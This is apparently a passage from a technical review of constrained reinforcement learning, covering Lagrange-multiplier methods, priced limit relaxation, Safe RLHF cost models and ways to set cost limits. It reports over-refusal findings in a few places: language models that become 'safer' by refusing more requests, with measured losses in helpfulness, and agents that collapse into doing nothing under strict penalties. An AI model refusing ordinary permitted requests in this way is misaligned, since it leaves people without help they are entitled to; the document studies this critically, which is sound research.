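*Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG* (Calian, Mankowitz and colleagues, 2020) considers limits that are undesirable but not catastrophic to break. For example, a robot may have an energy target, or a product team may want one metric to fall by no more than about X% without knowing whether that limit is achievable.

The policy's objective is still the ordinary Lagrangian, but the multiplier's step size becomes η₀e^z, where training adjusts z. The underlying algorithm, D4PG, learns from stored experience. Its critic predicts future penalised reward, r − λc, and its policy learns to pick the action with the highest prediction. The multiplier starts at zero, and each round has five steps:

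1. Draw an episode cost J_C from a store of past ones.
2. Update the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + η₀e^z(J_C − d)).
3. Draw a batch of stored experience and split it into a training part and a validation part.
4. Train the critic and the policy on the training part, using the new λ.
5. Measure the critic's squared prediction error on the validation part and move z in the direction that reduces it.

The last step is possible because z affects λ, which in turn affects the critic's targets and its training. Working through the derivatives gives

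z ← z + 2ν · δ · c · η₀e^z · (J_C − d) · (1 − 2α_Q G)

Here ν is the step size for z, δ is the critic's target minus its prediction, and c is the cost of the step. α_Q is the critic's learning rate, and G is the dot product of the critic's gradients before and after its update.

The factor e^z lets the multiplier settle at a nearly constant value. If z falls from 0 to −5, the multiplier's step size drops to 0.7% of what it was, and z also changes far more slowly. The agent then trains as if the penalty were fixed.

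In a cart-pole swing-up task, Calian and colleagues saw z rise early on when the agent could both do the task and meet the limit, and fall when it could not. They attribute both changes to large violations, but the violation is positive in both cases, so the opposite directions must come from the other factors. One possibility is that a growing penalty keeps lowering the critic's targets. If the critic's predictions lag behind those targets, δ is negative, so a larger step would increase the error and z falls.

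The critic's prediction error doesn't measure how much reward a violation is worth. The paper doesn't prove where the multiplier settles, so its final value could be too low to prevent unsafe behavior or so high that the agent does almost nothing.

### Strict limits that looked infeasible

The experiments covered the pole task and three walking robots, each with three limits and four difficulty settings. Each step that breaks the rule has a cost of 1. The limits range from 0.057 to 0.745 and appear to apply to the share of such steps. Agents trained for 20,000 episodes with eight seeds. The table gives the average return, out of a maximum of 1,000, with the average amount over the limit in brackets.

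| Task | No constraint | Ordinary multiplier | Learned step size | Fixed weight 0.1 | Fixed weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 859 (0.40) | 583 (0.08) | 853 (0.20) | 855 (0.21) | 163 (0.00) |
| Two-legged walker | 982 (0.61) | 810 (0.00) | 976 (0.13) | 980 (0.14) | 913 (0.06) |
| Quadruped | 999 (0.35) | 906 (0.13) | 999 (0.17) | 999 (0.18) | 999 (0.16) |
| Humanoid | 870 (0.62) | 295 (0.47) | 857 (0.47) | 792 (0.53) | 662 (0.47) |

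The humanoid results are the best evidence for the method. With the ordinary multiplier, the agent lost two thirds of its return, yet it exceeded the limit by as much as the agent with the learned step size. The critic's design may have contributed to this result. The critic could only output values between −150 and 150, and with γ = 0.99, an agent that breaks the rule at every step has a discounted penalty of about 100λ. A multiplier much above 1.5 therefore pushes the value to the bottom of the range, where the critic can't represent the difference between bad actions and worse ones.

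In the other three tasks, the learned step size gave more return and more violation than the ordinary multiplier, so the ranking depends on how much a violation counts. Calian and colleagues subtract 1,000 times the overshoot from the return. Averaged over all tasks, this score is 678 for the learned step size, 641 for a fixed weight of 0.1 and 479 for the ordinary multiplier. The ordinary multiplier would score higher than the learned step size if the factor of 1,000 were raised above about 3,700, or above 1,300 for the walker alone.

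Calian and colleagues describe some of these settings as unsolvable, meaning that an agent can do the task but can't meet the limit. In the pole task, though, the limits were feasible. Agents with a fixed weight of 1 had an average overshoot of exactly zero across all 12 combinations, and because overshoot can't be negative, they must have met the limit in every one. They probably let the pole hang, since the rule restricts its speed only when it is nearly upright. The "unsolvable" case the paper analyses in detail, a limit of 0.115 at the hardest setting, is therefore a strict but feasible limit that conflicts with the task. Agents with the learned step size kept a reasonable return there by breaking a limit that the fixed-weight agents met.

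The designer also still has to choose η₀, which affected performance under both methods. The learned step size did better than the ordinary multiplier at every value tested, and its worst result roughly matched the ordinary multiplier's best.

### Putting a price on a looser limit

In *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Ding and colleagues make the trade-off explicit. The agent may loosen the limit by an amount u, but it pays a price h(u) that the designer chooses in advance:

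maximise J_R(π) − h(u) over π and u, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d + u

For any given u, the best return is R(d + u), the height of the return-cost curve at the loosened limit. The problem is therefore to maximise R(d + u) − h(u). Loosening the limit a little more raises the return at a rate equal to the curve's slope and raises the price at the rate h′(u). At the best u these rates are equal, and since the slope is the optimal multiplier,

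h′(u) = λ

The balance condition requires the marginal penalty for relaxing the limit to equal the multiplier. At a corner of the curve, the marginal penalty only has to lie between the slopes on either side.

Ding and colleagues call this point a resilient equilibrium, after the way ecosystems adapt to disruption. They took the idea from *Resilient Constrained Learning*, which adapts requirements such as fairness or robustness while a machine learning model trains. They prove that a resilient equilibrium always exists and that it is unique if h is strictly convex.

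In the three-behaviour example, relaxing the infeasible limit of 4 by u adds a penalty of (α/2)u², so the marginal penalty is αu. With α = 0.1, the marginal penalty is 0.6 at the corner, where the limit is 10. This is between the slopes of 1.2 to the left of the corner and 0.1 to the right, so the relaxation stops there. With α = 1, the marginal penalty already reaches the left-hand slope of 1.2 at a limit of 5.2.

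| α | Relaxed limit | Best return | Multiplier | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50 | 10 | 0.046 | Fast |
| 0.01 | 14 | 6.4 | 0.1 | Careful in 90% of episodes, otherwise fast |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6 | 0.6 | Careful |
| 1 | 5.2 | 0.24 | 1.2 | Standing still in 96% of episodes, otherwise careful |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 10 | Standing still |

With several limits, the balance condition applies to each separately. If all have the same α, the limit with the largest multiplier relaxes the most, because it reduces return the most per unit of cost. A designer can protect an important limit by giving it a higher α than the others.

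### Three updates at once

The algorithm updates the policy, the relaxation and the multiplier together. The policy improves on the penalised reward, and the other two change by

u ← u + η(λ − h′(u))

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d − u))

Both λ and u start at zero. While the agent is over the limit, λ rises. Once λ exceeds the marginal price, u rises too, and the limit loosens until a policy can meet it. The violation in the second formula then disappears, so λ stops growing.

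This basic version can oscillate. If the policy's cost stays fixed and the penalty for relaxing the limit by u is (α/2)u², the two updates spiral outwards whenever η is larger than α. A second, "optimistic" version damps the oscillation by taking a trial step, then computing the gradients for the real step at the trial point.

The usual theory assumes that some policy stays strictly below the original limit. Ding and colleagues assume only that some policy stays below a relaxed limit, which is much easier to satisfy. This assumption also gives a finite bound on the multiplier. With α = 0.1 and the limit relaxed from 4 to 10, standing still has a slack of 5, and the bound is 1.2, twice the multiplier's true value.

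In the basic version, the average errors in performance and constraint satisfaction provably shrink in proportion to 1/√T over T updates. In the optimistic version, the latest policy itself provably converges if h is strongly convex and all optimal policies visit any given state equally often. These proofs cover problems small enough to store each state's action probabilities in a table. They also assume that updates use exact values, and the paper leaves estimates from sampled episodes for future work.

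### Requirements beyond what any policy can reach

The experiments use limits that are infeasible in the strict sense. They set minimums on useful quantities, so relaxing a requirement means lowering it.

Ding and colleagues tested both versions on a randomly generated problem with 20 states and five actions, where the requirement was 8 but no policy could reach more than 5.56. They used a penalty of αu², so their α is half as large as in the formulas above, and tried α values of 0.03, 0.2 and 1 with a step size of 0.2. The optimistic version converged to the correct relaxation at all three values. The basic version converged at 0.2 and 1 but oscillated at 0.03. This matches the rule about spiralling, which predicts trouble below 0.1 for their form of the penalty.

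The other experiments use the monitoring problem, in which an agent must spend some time in each of two places and as much as possible in a third. With γ = 0.9, the agent has 10 discounted steps. It must earn 7 points in one place, at 1 point per step, and 9 points in the other, at 1.2 points per step. Together these requirements need 7 + 7.5 = 14.5 steps, more than the 10 available.

On a 10 × 10 grid, the optimistic algorithm without relaxation produced a policy that never monitored the third area, which is this task's equivalent of standing still. With relaxation, the agent divided its time among all three areas and earned more reward. In the three-state version, the algorithm relaxed one requirement more than the other, as the balance condition allows. These tests confirm the theory on small problems, but they don't show how this method would perform with a neural network and noisy cost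 estimates.

### A quadratic penalty on the multiplier

Priced relaxation is equivalent to adding a penalty on large multipliers. The relaxation adds the terms λu − (α/2)u² to the Lagrangian. For a given λ, the best choice is u = λ/α, and substituting it leaves λ²/(2α). The multiplier therefore minimises

max over π of L(π, λ) + λ²/(2α)

Under an infeasible limit, the first term falls without bound as λ grows, but only linearly, so the squared term eventually outweighs it. In the example with α = 0.1, the sum is 6 − 6λ + 5λ² for values of λ where careful driving is best. Its minimum is at λ = 0.6, the same multiplier as before.

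Yu and colleagues include the same quadratic term, λ²/(2κ), in their structural dual adaptation, so κ plays the role of α. They note that adding it to the ordinary multiplier objective makes the response to a fixed policy continuous. Setting the derivative to zero gives

λ = κ · max(0, J_C − d)

up to the cap on λ. That is a purely proportional penalty with gain κ. The violation it leaves, λ/κ, is exactly the relaxation that the price allows.

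A gradient update, used instead of an exact solution, changes the multiplier by η(J_C − d − λ/α), so the multiplier loses a fraction η/α of its value at every update. This is equivalent to replacing the sum of past violations with a weighted average, one of the remedies for windup. A quadratic penalty on relaxing the limit therefore also helps an over-cautious agent recover near a strict limit.

A quadratic penalty on relaxation also loosens feasible limits, because the penalty for a small relaxation is close to zero. With α = 0.1 in the example, a limit of 25 becomes 26 and a limit of 8 becomes 10. Yu and colleagues avoid much of this loosening by adding a second cost signal, the average cost weighted towards episodes with high penalised returns, so the penalty on cost can start before the agent reaches the limit.

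Their tests on the Ant Velocity task, with a limit of 25, compare variants with and without this early start:

| Variant | Final cost | Updates over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic term, penalty starting at the limit | 51.4 | 52.9% |
| Quadratic term, penalty starting at half the limit | 25.5 | 24.8% |
| Full method | 19.7 | 6.7% |

All three use the weighted cost, so the first only approximates penalized relaxation. Its cost also varied widely between runs (standard deviation 50). The pattern still fits the theory. Yu and colleagues did not test an infeasible limit, and their bound on violations assumes that some policy has a cost strictly below the limit.

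A constant penalty of p per unit of relaxation would leave feasible limits unchanged as long as p exceeds λ*. Under an infeasible limit, the multiplier would rise to p and stop. A hard cap on the multiplier therefore also relaxes the limit at a constant penalty per unit.

### Should a safety limit yield to reward?

A designer may object that a safety requirement should not be relaxed in exchange for more reward. If a hospital can accept at most 4 collisions, a robot that averages 10 is unacceptable however much reward it earns, and neither method should be used to justify it. Calian and colleagues restrict their method to cases where violations are not catastrophic.

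Every policy breaks an infeasible limit, as the usual reply points out, but some break it by more than others. Standing still has a cost of 5, and careful driving, the result at α = 0.1, has a cost of 10. The limit's infeasibility is a reason to accept some violation, but not to accept a larger one in exchange for reward. A designer who puts safety first can set α to 1.2 or more, which makes the robot stand still. If even a cost of 5 is too high, the designer should not deploy the robot.

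It is also fair to object that α is one more number to choose. In the example with a limit of 4, any α from about 0.017 to 0.2 leads to careful driving, and so does any fixed penalty weight from 0.1 to 1.2. Both ranges are about twelvefold, so α is no easier to choose than a fixed weight. Like a step size, α also has to be rescaled when the units of reward or cost change.

Relaxing the limit with a penalty on the amount of relaxation is more useful when the designer doesn't know whether the limit is feasible. If the agent can meet the limit without losing return, the multiplier is zero and the limit doesn't change, whereas a fixed penalty might still discourage useful behaviour. The algorithm also outputs the relaxed limit, so a designer who set a limit of 4 and sees 10 in the log can reject the result. This is harder when the only sign of trouble is a growing multiplier.

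### Recognising an infeasible limit

*The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a state from which no policy can satisfy the constraint and a policy that merely fails to satisfy it. The paper studies constraints that must hold at every step rather than on average, and identifies insufficient training and a badly designed constraint as the two causes of failure.

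One example is a car that has to brake in time. After 50 training steps, the policy drove the car into a state where it could no longer satisfy the training constraint, some time before the actual safety violation. After 10,000 steps, the car stayed safe. A badly designed constraint can also cause violations. A controller that plans by predicting the car's motion braked too late when it checked the constraint over too few future steps, and checking further ahead solved the problem. A persistent violation during training is therefore weak evidence that the limit itself is infeasible.

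Another approach is to reduce the violation first and pursue reward only once the agent is within its limits. As Yu and colleagues describe it, *Safe and Balanced* by Gu, Sel and colleagues (2025) balances several reward objectives and updates the policy to reduce cost when the agent breaks a constraint. Under a strict version of this rule, an agent with an infeasible limit would never return to pursuing reward. In the three-behaviour example, the robot would learn to stand still at a limit of 4, as with a growing multiplier, but no multiplier would build up. The final cost would also indicate how low a limit can go, as it does when training on cost alone.

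Priced relaxation offers a related test, although Ding and colleagues don't propose it. Under a feasible limit, raising α shrinks the relaxation towards zero. Under an infeasible one, the relaxation can't fall below the distance to the nearest feasible limit:

| Limit | u at α = 1 | u at α = 10 | u at α = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (feasible) | 1.2 | 0.12 | 0.012 |
| 4 (infeasible) | 1.2 | 1 | 1 |

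The two cases look identical at α = 1, so the test needs at least two training runs. An undertrained agent can make a feasible limit look infeasible in this test too.

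## Safe RLHF: a limit on a language model's learned cost score

In most of the robot tasks, cost counts unsafe steps, so it is clear what a limit of 25 allows. No simulator can count the harm in a written answer, so Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained a neural network to score how harmful an answer is and used a Lagrange multiplier to limit the average score.

Safe RLHF extends reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In ordinary RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to write answers that score highly. The language model is the policy, each word or part of a word is an action, and one answer is an episode. In Safe RLHF, reward and cost are both assigned at the end of the answer, so the episode cost is the average cost score per answer.

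### Two judgements and two models

Crowdworkers first labelled each answer as safe or unsafe. A safe answer had to pose no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence or privacy violation. The crowdworkers then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For example, a detailed answer to a question about becoming a serial killer would rank higher for helpfulness but lower for harmlessness.

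The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings. The cost model C learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. If answer a is more harmful than answer b, the loss for the pair is

−log σ(C(a) − C(b)) − log σ(s_a C(a)) − log σ(s_b C(b))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), and s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term pushes the more harmful answer's score above the other's. It depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change it. The other two terms fix the zero point by pushing the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it.

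A score of 0 therefore marks the border between safe and unsafe. If the model is well calibrated, σ(C) is the probability that a crowdworker would label the answer unsafe. This probability is 50% at a score of 0, about 95% at 3 and about 5% at −3.

### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues first wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost instead. They trained the model in three rounds:

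| Round | Cost limit | Starting multiplier | Multiplier step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 3 | −3 | 1 | 0.04 |

The starting model, Alpaca-7B, gave harmful answers to 53.08% of the test prompts. After the third round, the share was 2.45%, and human judges found the answers more helpful. But each round also had new prompts, new labels and a new cost model, so these results don't show how much the limit contributed.

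The multiplier update is a variant of the plain gradient update that works on the logarithm of λ:

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(J_C − d)

This keeps λ positive without a floor, but it makes the size of each update depend on λ. With a step size α of 0.04 and answers whose cost is 1 above the limit, one update raises a λ of 1 by about 0.04 but a λ of 0.1 by only 0.0004. Under an infeasible limit, λ grows faster with each update. If the cost stays 1 above the limit, 27 updates raise λ from 1 to about 176, while plain gradient updates would raise it to 2.08. A cap on λ is therefore even more important with this rule than with the plain gradient update.

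Two features of the objective limit the damage from a large multiplier λ. Dai and colleagues divide the objective by 1 + λ, and they penalise the model for moving away from its starting behaviour. They split this penalty equally between reward and cost, so its weight in the objective stays the same however large λ becomes.

Dai and colleagues also compared their method with seven fixed penalty weights: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 judged the answers against those of Alpaca-7B. The two lowest weights and the three highest improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but they found that the adjustable multiplier still did better. The comparison shows that the weight matters, but it is weaker evidence for automatic adjustment, because a weight between those tested could have done better. In the robot experiments of Spoor and colleagues, neither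 fixed nor adjustable multipliers were consistently best.

### What a limit of −3 allows

Because cost scores can be negative, a very safe answer can offset a harmful one in the average. If every answer scored −3, crowdworkers would label about 5% of them unsafe. The average would also be −3 if 90% of the answers scored −4.5 and 10% scored 10.5, but then about 11% would be unsafe, most of them severely. Costs in the robot benchmarks can't be negative, so a safe episode can't reduce the total.

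The average also depends on the prompts. Suppose a model's answers score −6 on harmless prompts and −1 on dangerous ones. With equal numbers of both, the average is −3.5, which meets a limit of −3. If 80% of the prompts are dangerous, the average is −2 and the same model breaks the limit. Dai and colleagues changed the mix of prompts in each round, so a limit of −3 did not set the same requirement in rounds two and three.

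Training also affects the scale of the scores. In the last two rounds, Dai and colleagues added 0.01 times the squared score to the cost model's loss, which pulls scores towards zero. For an answer that is certainly safe, the label term alone would push the score down indefinitely, but the added penalty stops it near −3. The rankings can push the scores of the safest answers below that. A cost model with a different penalty would have a different range of scores, so a limit of −3 could be easy or impossible to meet.

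The cost model also makes mistakes, putting about 15% of test answers on the wrong side of zero in the second and third rounds. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue that the model reacts to keywords. They give examples of safe answers with positive scores. One tells a novelist that a character can't realistically pick a lock without a lockpick, and another refuses a request but contains the words "dangerous" and "unethical".

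They also attribute the errors to the loss. K answers to a prompt give K(K − 1)/2 comparisons but only K safety labels, so they argue that the rankings could outweigh the labels. That count doesn't match the published loss, which repeats both answers' labels in every comparison. If the rankings agree with the labels and the model can score each answer freely, no safe answer scores above zero when the loss is minimised. If the highest-scoring safe answer were above zero, its label would push its score down harder than the rankings would push it up. The errors more likely come from noisy labels or from how the network generalises between similar answers.

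### Two cost models in one experiment

In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) varied the limit directly. Their method builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. They updated the multiplier with one of Dai and colleagues' published cost models and scored the final answers with another, so the limits and the costs below are in different units.

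| Limit (first cost model) | Average cost (second cost model) | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | −2.5 | −12.3 |
| 1.495 | 3.0 | −10.0 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | −4.3 |
| 1.6 | 5.6 | 1.7 |

Looser limits made answers both more helpful and more harmful, as expected. But raising the limit by 0.2 raised the measured cost by 8.1. A difference in scale between the limit and the measured cost may explain part of this, but it can't explain why raising the limit by 0.005, from 1.495 to 1.5, increased helpfulness more than twice as much as the previous increase of 0.095.

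Unstable training is a likely cause. Du and colleagues updated the model only 20 times, with 16 prompts per update. They started the multiplier λ at 2, with a step size of 0.5 and a cap of 10. If their code uses Dai and colleagues' formula, a cost 1 above the limit would raise λ from 2 to 5.4 in a single update.

The table is also hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that adjusting the multiplier clearly improved on a fixed value of 2. With a fixed multiplier of 3, Du and colleagues report a cost of −10.6 and a helpfulness score of 0.1, better on both measures than three of the table's four rows. The sweep confirms the direction of the effect but is not a reliable measure of its size.

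### Limits for a frozen Llama model

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues report the clearest sweep over limits in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (July 2026). They keep the language model frozen, sample 20 answers to each prompt and choose the one with the highest R − λC. They find λ in advance from 2,000 prompts with 20 answers each.

The limit was −4 for Llama-3.2-3B because its average cost was already low before any safety adjustment, and 0.8 for Qwen-2.5-3B because it needed a looser limit. Both models were also trained with Safe RLHF for comparison, using the same limits.

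By Dai and colleagues' definition, a limit of 0.8 would allow the average answer to score on the unsafe side of zero. But Chittepu and colleagues describe training their cost model with the standard pairwise objective. If they left out the safety labels, zero has no special meaning, and neither −4 nor 0.8 indicates how safe the answers are.

They tried eight limits to justify the choice for Llama. Each row below shows results for the best of 20 answers from the frozen model, not for a model trained with Safe RLHF.

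| Cost limit | Multiplier | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −2.00 | 0 | −3.503 |
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.503 |
| −3.50 | 0.066 | −3.641 |
| −3.75 | 0.266 | −3.887 |
| −4.00 | 0.605 | −4.131 |
| −4.25 | 1.662 | −4.376 |
| −4.50 | 17.373 | −4.519 |
| −5.00 | Infeasible | |

Limits of −2 and −3 have no effect because the most helpful answers already meet them. Tightening the limit from −4 to −4.25 nearly triples the multiplier, and tightening it again to −4.5 makes the multiplier ten times larger. The average cost stays below every feasible limit, partly because Chittepu and colleagues deliberately chose the multiplier from the high end of its estimated range.

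Their theory explains the steep rise. In an idealised version of the method, the average cost falls with λ at the rate

Var(C)/β

where Var(C) is the variance of the cost among answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts, and β is the weight of a penalty for departing from the frozen model. As λ rises, the method selects safer answers with increasingly similar costs, so the variance shrinks and each further reduction needs a larger increase in λ. In the table, the cost falls by about 1.2 per unit of λ between the limits of −3.5 and −3.75, but by only 0.009 per unit between −4.25 and −4.5. The formula also implies a smooth response, without the sudden switches of the three-behaviour robot.

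The limit of −5 is infeasible only for this method. The same model might reach it with more than 20 answers to choose from, or with further training.

The sweep doesn't report helpfulness, but Chittepu and colleagues tested a multiplier of 2 separately. According to learned reward and cost models, it made the answers less helpful than a multiplier of 0.6 did, and only slightly less harmful. GPT-4o-mini's ratings, however, barely changed between multipliers of 0, 0.6 and 2. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini merges helpfulness and harmlessness into one rating of overall quality, because its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned models. Alternatively, a cost difference of less than 1 may be too small for a reader to notice.

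### Lost helpfulness and very short answers

A language model can become safer by refusing more requests, just as a robot can by standing still. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) measures how much safety training worsens a model's responses to ordinary instructions. A version of DPO with a safety term gave harmless answers in 78.6% of cases, but its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, was 15.7%. A method that sets a separate constraint for each training example gave harmless answers in 96.6% of cases and had a win rate of 45.0% against the original model. It also stayed much closer to the original model.

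A single fixed penalty was too strong for safe prompts and too weak for unsafe ones. These results show that safety training can make a model much less helpful, and that much of this loss is avoidable. They don't measure how the loss grows as an average-cost limit tightens.

A language model has collapsed into doing almost nothing under a limit on a cost that designers can count. In *LACONIC*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) limited the average length of a model's answers to mathematics problems. For an answer of L tokens (words or parts of words) and a limit of B, the ordinary cost is (L − B)/B. While λ is above zero, this cost rewards the model for every token saved, even in answers already within the limit. In their tests, it caused the model to give extremely short answers.

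Liu and colleagues changed the cost to zero for answers within the length limit B and capped the multiplier at B/(L_max − B), where L_max is the maximum answer length. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, so the cap ensures that a long correct answer never scores below a short wrong one. With a limit of 2,000 tokens and a maximum of 4,000, the cap is 1.

Averaged over four test sets, the trained model answered 50.3% of problems correctly with 2,462 tokens per answer, compared with 51.1% and 5,176 tokens for the original model. A limit that holds on average in training may not hold on new prompts, and here the answers exceeded the limit of 2,000 tokens, probably because the tests used other problems and allowed up to 32,000 tokens.

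### Alternatives to an average score

Pandit and colleagues replace the learned ranking score with a classifier that outputs a number between 0 (safe) and 1 (unsafe). A limit on the average of this number is easier to interpret, and a very safe answer can't offset much harm. They also replace the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty, λ × max(0, J_C − d). If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the best policy under this penalty exceeds the limit by at most R_max/λ. For example, if R_max is 10 and λ is 100, the violation is at most 0.1. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantee covers the average cost, not the cost of each answer.

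Human evaluators preferred their model in about 60% of comparisons. But the cost model, its training data and the penalty all changed together, so the result doesn't show which change helped. Dai and colleagues had also tried using a safety classifier's output as the cost, which reduced harm much less than their own cost model did.

Other proposals deal with harmful answers that an average cost can hide. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compare the new model's whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model. The new model must be no more likely than the reference to exceed any given cost level. A model that gives extremely harmful answers 10% of the time would fail, however safe its other answers are, if the reference gives such answers 1% of the time.

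*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) limits the average human-rated harm of the worst answers, such as the worst 10%. The method uses machine ratings to choose among sampled answers, and it needs fewer samples when these ratings agree better with human ones.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) keeps the limit on average cost but trains with a pessimistic version of it, and the model must then pass a separate safety test. This protects against errors from estimating the average on too few answers, but a model can still pass if a few of its answers are very harmful.

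### Robot findings tested on language models

Some problems with the relative scale of reward and cost also arise in language models. *Faithful GRPO* (2026) trains models to reason about images. Like the method of Girgis and colleagues, it standardises reward and constraints separately, so that a constraint keeps its influence even when it varies little within a group of answers.

| Finding from robot tasks | Evidence from language models |
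|---|---|
| The multiplier rises steeply near the lowest achievable cost | Yes, in the frozen Llama model; not tested in training |
| A fixed penalty weight can be too high or too low | Yes, in Dai and colleagues' comparison |
| The order of combining and standardising changes the multiplier's effect | Yes, in Girgis and colleagues' comparison |
| Too strong a penalty can make an agent stop doing its task | Yes, for limits on answer length |
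| The best update rule depends on the limit | Not tested |
| Larger rewards delay the multiplier's effect | Not tested |
| The starting multiplier can do lasting harm | Not tested separately from other settings |
| The multiplier keeps growing in training under an infeasible limit | Not tested |
| Windup keeps an agent too cautious after a violation | Not tested |

A fairly simple experiment would fill several of these gaps. Researchers could train one model with Safe RLHF at several limits, including one below the lowest cost the model can reach, while keeping the cost model and prompts fixed. People would then need to count harmful answers and unnecessary refusals, because the cost score doesn't measure whether the model is still useful.

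## How practitioners choose a cost limit

Practitioners may choose a cost limit to express a safety requirement, or to make a benchmark task hard enough to separate good algorithms from bad ones. A limit that works well for one purpose may be useless for the other. Most procedures in the research literature set limits for benchmarks.

### Working back from acceptable harm

A designer with a safety requirement can calculate the limit from the harm people will accept. Suppose a warehouse operator accepts one damaged item a week, one contact in 50 causes damage, and the robot runs 2,000 episodes a week. The robot may make 50 contacts a week, or 0.025 per episode. If cost counts unsafe steps, as in Safety Gym, and a contact lasts ten steps on average, the limit is 0.25, a hundredth of the usual limit of 25.

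This limit doesn't depend on how well any agent performs, so it stays the same when algorithms improve. But it is sensitive to the damage rate. If one contact in five causes damage, the right limit is ten times lower. The designer also doesn't know whether any policy can meet the limit.

### Half the speed of an unconstrained agent

A common alternative is to train an agent without the constraint, measure its cost and set the limit to a fraction of that cost. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, did this to test FOCOPS, an algorithm that finds an improved policy within the limit and then trains the network to imitate it. The cost of each step was the robot's speed. They trained PPO without a constraint for a million steps on six simulated robots and set each limit to 50% of the speed that PPO reached. With their discount factor of γ = 0.99,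 a steady speed of 1 metre per second gives a discounted cost of about 100.

| Robot | Cost limit | Steady speed allowed (m/s) | FOCOPS return relative to unconstrained PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 103.12 | 1.03 | 83% |
| HalfCheetah | 151.99 | 1.52 | 42% |
| Hopper | 82.75 | 0.83 | 101% |
| Humanoid | 20.14 | 0.20 | 87% |
| Swimmer | 24.52 | 0.25 | 37% |
| Walker2d | 81.89 | 0.82 | 87% |

The same percentage reduced the return by almost two thirds in Swimmer but not at all in Hopper. Differences in how the tasks reward agents likely explain this. In HalfCheetah and Swimmer, agents earn almost all of their reward from speed. In the other four tasks, they also earn a bonus for every step they stay upright, which a speed limit leaves intact.

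A NeurIPS reviewer of *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (FOCOPS, 2020) asked how and why Zhang and colleagues chose a cost limit of 50% of the unconstrained cost, and wanted to see the methods compared at other levels. The paper does report a test at 25%, 50% and 75%, with ten seeds each, and FOCOPS learned to meet all three limits. But the test included only FOCOPS, so it can't show whether PPO-Lagrangian or TRPO-Lagrangian would rank differently at 25% or 75%.

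The limit also depends on the reference run. Safety-Gymnasium's speed limit for HalfCheetah is about twice as high, because it is half of PPO's top speed. Training the reference agent for longer would usually raise the limit too, because the agent would run faster.

A more serious flaw for a safety requirement is that this procedure gives a more dangerous environment a looser limit. For the Car robot in the Goal task, setting the limit at half of unconstrained PPO's cost would give about 30 in level 1 and 108 in level 2, which has more hazards. The percentage also doesn't show whether a limit is infeasible. In the three-behaviour example, fast driving has a cost of 50, so 50% gives a limit of 25 with plenty of slack, 10% gives a limit of 5 with no slack, and 5% gives a limit that no behaviour can meet.

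### Limits as frequencies

Roy and colleagues object to running a separate experiment just to find a sensible range for the limit. They set each cost to 1 when the agent shows a certain behaviour and 0 otherwise, so the designer can state the limit as a share of time. For example, their video-game character may spend at most 1% of its steps in lava.

The link to a discounted cost takes three steps. Let P_t be the probability that the character is in lava at step t. Since the cost is 1 in lava and 0 elsewhere, its expected value at step t is P_t, and the discounted episode cost is

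J_C = P₀ + γP₁ + γ²P₂ + … + γ^T P_T

The weights add up to Z = 1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^T, so J_C/Z is a weighted average of the probabilities, a frequency between 0 and 1. To keep this frequency below f, the designer sets the limit to d = fZ.

For an episode of 1,000 steps and a frequency of 1%, the limit depends strongly on the discount factor:

| γ | Z | Limit for a frequency of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 1,000 | 10 |
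| 0.99 | about 100 | about 1 |
| 0.9 | about 10 | about 0.1 |

The weighted frequency can be far from the actual frequency because early steps count for more. With γ = 0.9, a character that stays safe for 50 steps and then stands in lava for the remaining 950 has a weighted frequency of 0.5%. Roy and colleagues avoid this by updating the multiplier with the plain average over a batch of recent steps. They use a discount factor below 1 only for the critics, to make training numerically stable.

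A limit expressed as a frequency is easy to understand, and the designer can choose it without a reference run. The designer can also restate a minimum as a maximum. For example, "look at the marker at least 90% of the time" becomes a cost of 1 for each step spent not looking, with a limit of 10% of steps.

But low frequencies are hard to measure. In their larger game world, Roy and colleagues limited time in lava to 0.1% and estimated it from batches of 5,000 steps, so an agent exactly at the limit would average five steps in lava per batch. If those steps were independent, the count would typically vary by about two from batch to batch. But an agent that enters lava often stays for several steps, so the real variation is probably larger.

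An agent can also lower the frequency of unsafe steps without becoming safer. Suppose the character spends two steps in lava on a 40-step trip to its goal, where the episode ends. That is 5% of its time. If it first waits on safe ground for 160 steps, the share falls to 1%, although it crosses the same lava. Discounting discourages waiting, which delays the reward, but doesn't rule it out. Waiting wouldn't help the agent meet a limit on the number of lava steps per episode.

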